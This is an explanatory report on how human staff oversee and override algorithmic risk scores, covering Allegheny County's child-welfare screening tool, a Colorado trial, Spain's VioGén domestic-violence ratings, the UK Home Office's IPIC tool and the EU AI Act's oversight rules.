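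Suppose two families both have a score of 12 on the screen. The first family's score is correct, but the second's should be 18 because the software has missed several earlier reports. Staff who follow the score alone will investigate both families equally often, while staff who read the records or listen closely to the caller will investigate the second family more often.

Staff investigated families more often when the score on the screen was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. After investigating, the county provided services to more than half of the families whose score was too low and 15% of the others, so staff had good reason to treat them differently.

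An override rate could not have shown this, because it does not distinguish staff who defer to the tool from staff who independently agree with it. Comparing families with the same displayed score holds the tool's influence constant, so any difference in how staff treat them must come from something else the staff know.

The reverse comparison, between families with the same correct score but different displayed scores, measures deference more directly. Among cases that should have been flagged, staff investigated about the same share regardless of what the screen showed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

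### Where staff may have deferred

The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Staff investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken flag, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, which suggests that they recognised some of the mistakes. But De-Arteaga and colleagues counted only 41 mistaken flags when they reanalysed the data in 2022, so the difference could easily be chance.

The 2022 analysis also compared these 41 cases with similar cases that had no flag. Staff were more likely to investigate when the mistaken flag appeared (p = 0.02, above the study's strict threshold of 0.01), and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. These results hint at automation bias. Even if staff followed mistaken flags less often than correct ones, they may still have investigated some families only because of the flag.

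Such a pattern would make sense, because screeners needed a supervisor's approval and a documented reason to leave a flagged family alone, but not to investigate one. Steinhart recommends an approval rule to discourage careless overrides, but the rule can also discourage staff from correcting the tool.

The fault did not affect families at random, which makes the more encouraging result about scores that were too low harder to interpret. In the 2022 analysis, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for families whose score was too low as for families at the same level of risk whose score was correct. If staff had only ignored the mistake, the odds should have been equal. The families with low scores were probably riskier in ways that even the correct score did not measure, and their investigations also led to services more often. Staff might therefore have investigated even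 more of them if they had seen the correct score.

Staff in Allegheny County were also well placed to notice mistakes, because the records they consulted still contained the correct history and many of them had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child-abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for concern, because it found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool. The newer workers may have been deferring to the tool, or they may have learned to weigh a family's history much as it does.

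### Racial gaps with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues found that staff overrides in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap in decisions to investigate, whereas judges' overrides in Kentucky widened the gap in bail decisions. They compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more.

After they had written the paper, the county sent them better data, and they repeated the calculations in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*". These are the corrected shares of children investigated:

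| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff hardly narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates compared with their earlier decisions, but relying on the tool alone would have made it much wider. Part of that wider gap could reflect the cutoff of 15, which would have led to more investigations overall. In 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed that difference by comparing the tool with staff at the same total number of investigations. Relying on the tool would still have led to investigations in 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of the others, compared with 62% and 53% for staff.

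A narrower gap does not mean that the overrides were well judged, because almost any disagreement with the tool would have narrowed it. Cheng and colleagues' original counts, from before the correction, imply these override rates:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool alone would investigate | 18,536 | 11,013 |
| Of these, staff did not investigate | 31% | 35% |
| Tool alone would not investigate | 7,587 | 10,610 |
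| Of these, staff investigated | 45% | 40% |

Following the tool's recommendations would have meant investigating 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 points. Under staff decisions the gap was 9 points, even though staff were slightly more likely to add investigations for Black children than for white children and slightly less likely to drop recommended ones. The gap narrowed because frequent overrides in both directions pull the two rates together; deciding every case by coin toss would have removed it entirely. If staff had overridden the tool at the same rates for both races, the gap would have been about 5 points.

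Cheng and colleagues also tried to compare accuracy, but the result reversed in the corrected analysis. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected one, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. The measure is also doubtful because it relies partly on whether a child later entered foster care, which is less likely if nobody investigates. When staff chose not to investigate a child but following the tool would have led to an investigation, their decision could make the tool look wrong.

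### Why staff disagreed with the tool

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Many of their reasons for overriding the tool involved facts it left out or could not interpret. Screeners complained that it did not account for the allegation itself. In one case, the tool recommended no investigation of a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medication. The screener considered the allegation serious, noticed a similar earlier report and planned to override.

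In another case, a judge asked the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave it a 20. The screener saw no point in investigating the home of a child who wasn't living there. Staff also described families that the county had just investigated and cleared. When an anonymous caller repeated the allegation, the tool rated them high-risk again.

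Six screeners and three supervisors thought that the tool scored families too high if they had used many public services, and too low if they had not. One screener said that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance. The county had removed welfare benefits from the tool in November 2018, more than two years before the interview. Other records, such as public mental health treatment, could still have had a similar effect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) acknowledges in a review of research on such tools that staff knew little about how the tool calculated its scores. Some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Staff could therefore have overridden the tool to correct a bias it no longer had.

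Five screeners said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they paid no attention to race. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome", which fits the arithmetic above. The interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers had shown staff figures on racial gaps before asking about them, so the answers are better evidence of how staff think about the tool than of what caused the earlier results.

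More recently, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their view, they usually kept it and said that the tool relied too much on the past or lacked context. These criticisms are reasonable, but a caseworker can make them about any unwelcome score, so they do not show that a particular override was right.

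### Did the tool reduce racial gaps?

Allegheny County says the tool has reduced racial disparities. Its main evidence is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool. According to the county's review, which used an earlier draft of the paper, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk cases. The gap in removals from home after an investigation fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

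De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such improvement. In their data, staff investigated Black children's cases about 9 percentage points more often than others both before and after the tool arrived. Their data end in 2017, while the county's chart of Rittenhouse and colleagues' results uses cases from July 2019 to December 2020, when a later version of the tool was in use.

The studies also measure different racial gaps. If staff investigate nearly every child with a top score, Black and white children with that score are almost equally likely to be investigated. But a larger share of Black children have top scores. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children reached the level for a mandatory flag, compared with 20.8% of white children. A strict rule for high scores can therefore reduce the gap among children with the same score without reducing the gap among all children.

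### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of this shows whether children are safer when staff have a score and can depart from it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this with 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Vaithianathan and colleagues had also built this county's tool, which also gave scores from 1 to 20. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years, while a score of 1 meant less than 0.5%.

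Teams of about five workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. They could see the score for about half of the families, chosen at random. The score came with no default decision or mandatory flag, and nobody needed approval to depart from it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, which exist whether or not the county investigates. Children whose team could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, a fall of 0.034 visits per child from an average of 0.166. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), but a combined index of six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Together, these results are moderate evidence of a benefit.

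Teams achieved this without investigating more families or following the scores more closely. They investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, whether or not they could see the scores. An auditor who measured only agreement between scores and decisions would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

But teams that saw the score chose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Teams that saw the score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Something similar may have happened in Allegheny County, where staff investigated more of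 the cases that should have been flagged, even when the fault had hidden the flag.

Requiring teams to investigate every high-scoring child would probably have made the results worse, according to Grimon and Mills's simulations. The score did not account for the current allegation. In the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might do little for them. The score estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care, not how much the child would gain from an investigation.

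The trial's results on race are less certain, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. Some groups in this comparison had only about two dozen children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes another randomised trial, with 4,752 reports in Northampton County. Showing supervisors a score did increase foster-care placements and services for the children at highest risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, with no sign that it widened racial disparities. Staff can evidently benefit from a score in different ways, whether their agreement with it rises or stays the same.

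### The tool today

Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool as still in use. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article critical of such tools, reports that the federal government opened an inquiry in 2022 into whether the tool discriminates against disabled people and had published no findings by July 2026. The article also reports that federal officials were offering up to ten grants for child-welfare agencies to try out predictive tools, including at hotlines.

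The county has changed the tool several times, including its rules for recommendations. The tool no longer predicts repeat reports, because a family can be reported many times without any serious abuse. By April 2024, the default decision was "investigate" for a score of 18 to 20 if any child in the home was under 16, and "do not investigate" for a score of 1 to 12 if every child was at least 7. In the high-risk cases, staff see a label instead of the number.

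The low-risk default did not exist when the fault occurred. If the software missed part of a family's history today, the score could drop enough to select "do not investigate" automatically, and staff would have to override that decision to correct the mistake. The county's review reports that supervisors override the defaults "regularly" but gives no current rate.

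## Police and immigration staff who rarely depart from the tool in Spain and Britain

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to decide how much protection to give a woman whose partner or former partner has abused her. They can override it only to give her more protection, whereas supervisors in Allegheny County can override their tool's default decisions in either direction. The Spanish police reportedly override VioGén in about one case in 20. British immigration staff can reject a tool's recommendation about a migrant, but they reportedly have to give reasons only when they reject it.

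### How VioGén sets the level of protection

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her, checks what she says against other sources where possible, and answers 35 questions. The questions cover matters such as weapons, jealousy, threats of suicide and whether she has said she wants to leave. The software weights the answers, adds them up and converts the total into a rating of low, medium, high or extreme risk of another attack. Until 2025 there was also a "negligible" rating below low.

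The rating works as a recommendation because each level requires certain police measures. Women with low ratings mostly get follow-up calls. At higher levels, police patrol near the woman's home and track the man's movements, and an extreme rating can bring 24-hour protection.

The cutoffs are partly a policy choice, as they are in American bail tools. Eticas, a Spanish auditing organisation, produced *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) without access to the ministry's data. The audit reports that the designers of an earlier version of VioGén set the cutoffs partly to suit the resources available for protection. They could have set a lower cutoff for medium risk with more officers.

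### A rating that officers can only raise

The current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), lets officers raise a rating if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover. They cannot lower it, and they couldn't under the previous rules either.

According to officials in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), police accept about 95% of the tool's ratings. Eticas's audit gives the same figure, citing research that Zurita Bayona published in 2014. If the officials were repeating that research, their figure describes officers using a form that the ministry has since revised more than once.

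Spanish officers accepted the tool's rating in 95% of cases and raised it in the other 5%. US federal probation officers raised risk levels more than twice as often. But Spanish officers cannot lower a rating they think is too high, so any such disagreement counts as acceptance.

Officers also use their judgement when filling in the form, before the tool produces a rating. For *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), a University of Valencia team led by Martínez Garay interviewed two police officers. Both said that nearly every question on the form requires judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive. An officer who is worried about a woman can answer "yes" to the borderline questions and get a higher rating without an override. Officers can also redo the form for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police report.

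Officers have reasons to accept a rating they doubt. Raising the rating commits their unit to more work, and a police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Accepting it may also protect the officer from blame, as Albright suggests lenient recommendations did for judges in Kentucky. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and other police work on violence against women, said the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility".

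A less troubling explanation is that the ratings seldom need raising. According to Martínez Garay, the designers accepted many false alarms so that the tool would miss few women in danger.

### Women killed after low ratings

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her as low risk, and the police accepted the rating. She went home without police protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

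By 2024, partners or former partners had killed 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose their ratings, so The New York Times used reports from a judicial agency that covered 98 of the killings. In 55 of those 98 killings (56%), the woman's rating had been negligible or low. A later ABC News report puts the total number of women killed at 274.

The interior ministry replied that these ratings give an inaccurate picture of the tool. Some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. It added that killings are too rare to predict well, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Other changes in policing, the law or women's willingness to report could have contributed to that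 fall.

Most women in the system have low ratings, so many of the deaths will occur among them even if the tool ranks risk well. The 55 deaths therefore do not show that officers should have overridden those ratings. In 2024, 83% of women with open cases had a negligible or low rating, compared with 56% of the women killed. The comparison is rough, because ratings change over time and the deaths span many years, but it suggests that women with low ratings were less likely than others to be killed.

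An officer would also have to pick out the few women in mortal danger from a very large number whose cases look similar. In 2019 the ministry added a scale to VioGén for the risk of homicide. When the scale detects a high risk, the software automatically raises a negligible or low rating. In tests on past cases, the scale identified up to 84% of the women who were killed and correctly cleared about 60% of the others. If 30 women in every 100,000 are killed, it would flag 25 of them along with about 40,000 women who would survive, so about one flagged woman in 1,600 would be killed. An officer who overrode low ratings to prevent killings would face the same problem unless she knew something that set one woman apart.

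Police may miss information that could change a rating. Hemid's neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school said they had seen signs of trouble, but neighbours and school administrators told the newspaper that police had not interviewed them. An officer with that information might have overridden the tool to raise the rating, or answered the form differently and got a higher rating from the tool itself. Police may have erred by ending their questioning too soon rather than by trusting the software too much.

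Repeat attacks would be a better test of officers' overrides than killings, because repeat attacks are far more common. According to the ministry, about 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% with a low rating reported another attack. Researchers could compare women whose ratings officers raised with others with the same original rating, as Cohen and colleagues did for federal probation, but the data needed for this comparison are not public.

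As in probation, though, an override may prevent the outcome that researchers would count. Ministry researchers found repeat violence in 13.6% of cases with police protection and 38.7% of a group of 194 without it. Martínez Garay and her co-authors take this as evidence that protection works, though they urge caution because the unprotected group was small. Another reason for caution is that the unprotected cases were probably more dangerous than most, since police had closed them and then reopened them after a new complaint.

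A low rating can also influence a judge. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman asked a court near Seville for a restraining order after her husband had punched and choked her. The judge refused, citing her negligible rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state. Martínez Garay also warns that a high rating, though it may well justify a patrol, is weak grounds for a judge to restrict a man's liberty, because most women with high ratings are not attacked again.

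### What VioGén 2 changed

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced an overhaul called VioGén 2, which took effect that June. Officials called it a long-planned update, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The overhaul removed the negligible rating because some women who received it were later seriously attacked. Women who would once have had that rating now get at least the low-risk measures. Police must also enter more information, and some women receive a personalised safety plan.

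Officers still can't lower a rating. Merging the two lowest levels doesn't move anyone up to medium risk, so if the form underestimates a woman's danger, she still depends on an officer to notice. But police will no longer send a woman home with a rating that suggests she is in no danger, which might make her and a judge more cautious.

### The Home Office tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* says the tool automatically selects migrants and recommends them for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that it has been in use since 2019 or 2020, covers children as well as adults, and was being used on people facing removal among a group of about 41,000 asylum seekers.

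Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year requesting documents about the tool and obtained manuals for caseworkers and managers, a training guide and a redacted assessment of the risks to personal data. The Home Office withheld details of how the tool reaches its recommendations, arguing that migrants would use them to "game" the system (Privacy International, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*). The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information, upheld redactions to IPIC documents in its decision on a separate complaint.

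According to a Guardian report summarised by the immigration law site EIN, the training documents say officials must tick boxes and write an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but need not explain accepting one. Critics fear that staff will rubber-stamp the recommendations. The Home Office says the tool makes work more efficient by helping caseworkers decide what to deal with first. It has not said publicly how often caseworkers reject a recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the critics are right.

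### What a one-sided reason costs

A rule of this kind can lower the override rate even if officials think no better of the tool. Take an official who wants to decide correctly but is short of time. Let p be the chance, in her view, that a recommendation is wrong, L the cost to her of a wrong decision in either direction, and w the cost of writing a reason. She rejects the recommendation when

p × L > (1 − p) × L + w

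which simplifies to

p > 1/2 + w / 2L

If reasons cost nothing, she rejects any recommendation that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong decision bothers her as much as losing an hour, and writing a reason takes 12 minutes, she rejects only those with more than a 60% chance of being wrong. In this invented set of 100 cases, her beliefs are the same under every rule:

| Her estimate that the recommendation is wrong | Cases | No reasons required | Reasons only for rejecting | Reasons for either choice |
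|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 80 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Over 50%, up to 60% | 12 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Over 60% | 8 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Override rate | | 20% | 8% | 20% |

Requiring written reasons only for overrides cuts the override rate from 20% to 8%. Requiring equally long reasons for acceptances restores it to 20%, because the decision-maker then has to write the same amount either way, but it would take up time in all 100 cases. Requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances would take less time.

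The one-sided rule removes the overrides that officials are least sure of, which will improve decisions if their weak hunches are mostly wrong. But it filters overrides by confidence rather than accuracy, so an overconfident official will keep overriding. The rule also has less effect if nobody checks the reasons. ICE had a similar rule, but its staff often failed to explain releases that went against the tool.

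The same calculation applies to Spanish police, except that the downside of an override is the extra protection work. An officer with 100 women to look after may need to be very sure before she adds to her workload.

In August 2025 Privacy International filed its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), which covers IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. Privacy International argues that human review of the recommendations is inadequate and that migrants know too little about the tools to challenge them. The quality of review matters legally because British data protection law has extra safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO could ban unlawful uses, according to Computer Weekly, but it does not appear to have published a ruling by early December 2026.

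### What EU law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to the Home Office, but it may apply to VioGén, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Whether VioGén counts as AI is less clear. Martínez Garay and her co-authors think it doesn't, because it cannot learn or adapt once in use. However, the Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt, so their argument is not conclusive.

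Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", and to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

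VioGén's ban on lowering a rating is hard to reconcile with the power in Article 14 to reverse a tool's output. The ministry could reply that the article grants such powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that an unnecessary patrol does much less harm than a missed attack. A rule like the Home Office's, which requires officials to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation, would probably be allowed because they remain free to reject it. Article 14 also requires only that overseers can be aware of automation bias, so an agency does not have to show that its staff resist it.

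These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original Act set a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities were already using.

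### Whether overseers catch bad recommendations

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, especially when they saw it before forming their own view. Ujué Agudo told The New York Times that people should state their decision before they see the AI's. If Spanish police did this, the ministry could measure how often a rating changed an officer's mind, which the 95% figure doesn't measure.

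*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

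Results from the Netherlands are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, but a repeat with 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. The repeat took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had played a part, brought down the government. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. Awareness of the kind Article 14 describes may therefore help, though a training course is unlikely to make as strong an impression as the scandal did.

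Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, reviews 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Agudo makes a similar complaint about VioGén, that the system gets the credit for successes while failures are treated as human error.

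The first part of Green's argument is too sweeping if it means that people never catch a tool's mistakes. Staff in Allegheny County often made up for wrongly low scores, but they had the correct records, and many had experience from before the tool. A tired police officer with only a frightened woman's account to go on is much less able to catch a mistake. Whether oversight works seems to depend on conditions like these, and giving someone the legal power to override does not create them.

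Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. For VioGén, that evidence could include whether women with the same original rating were attacked again more or less often when an officer had raised the rating. For IPIC, the Home Office could have independent caseworkers decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendations, then compare their decisions with those of staff who had seen them.
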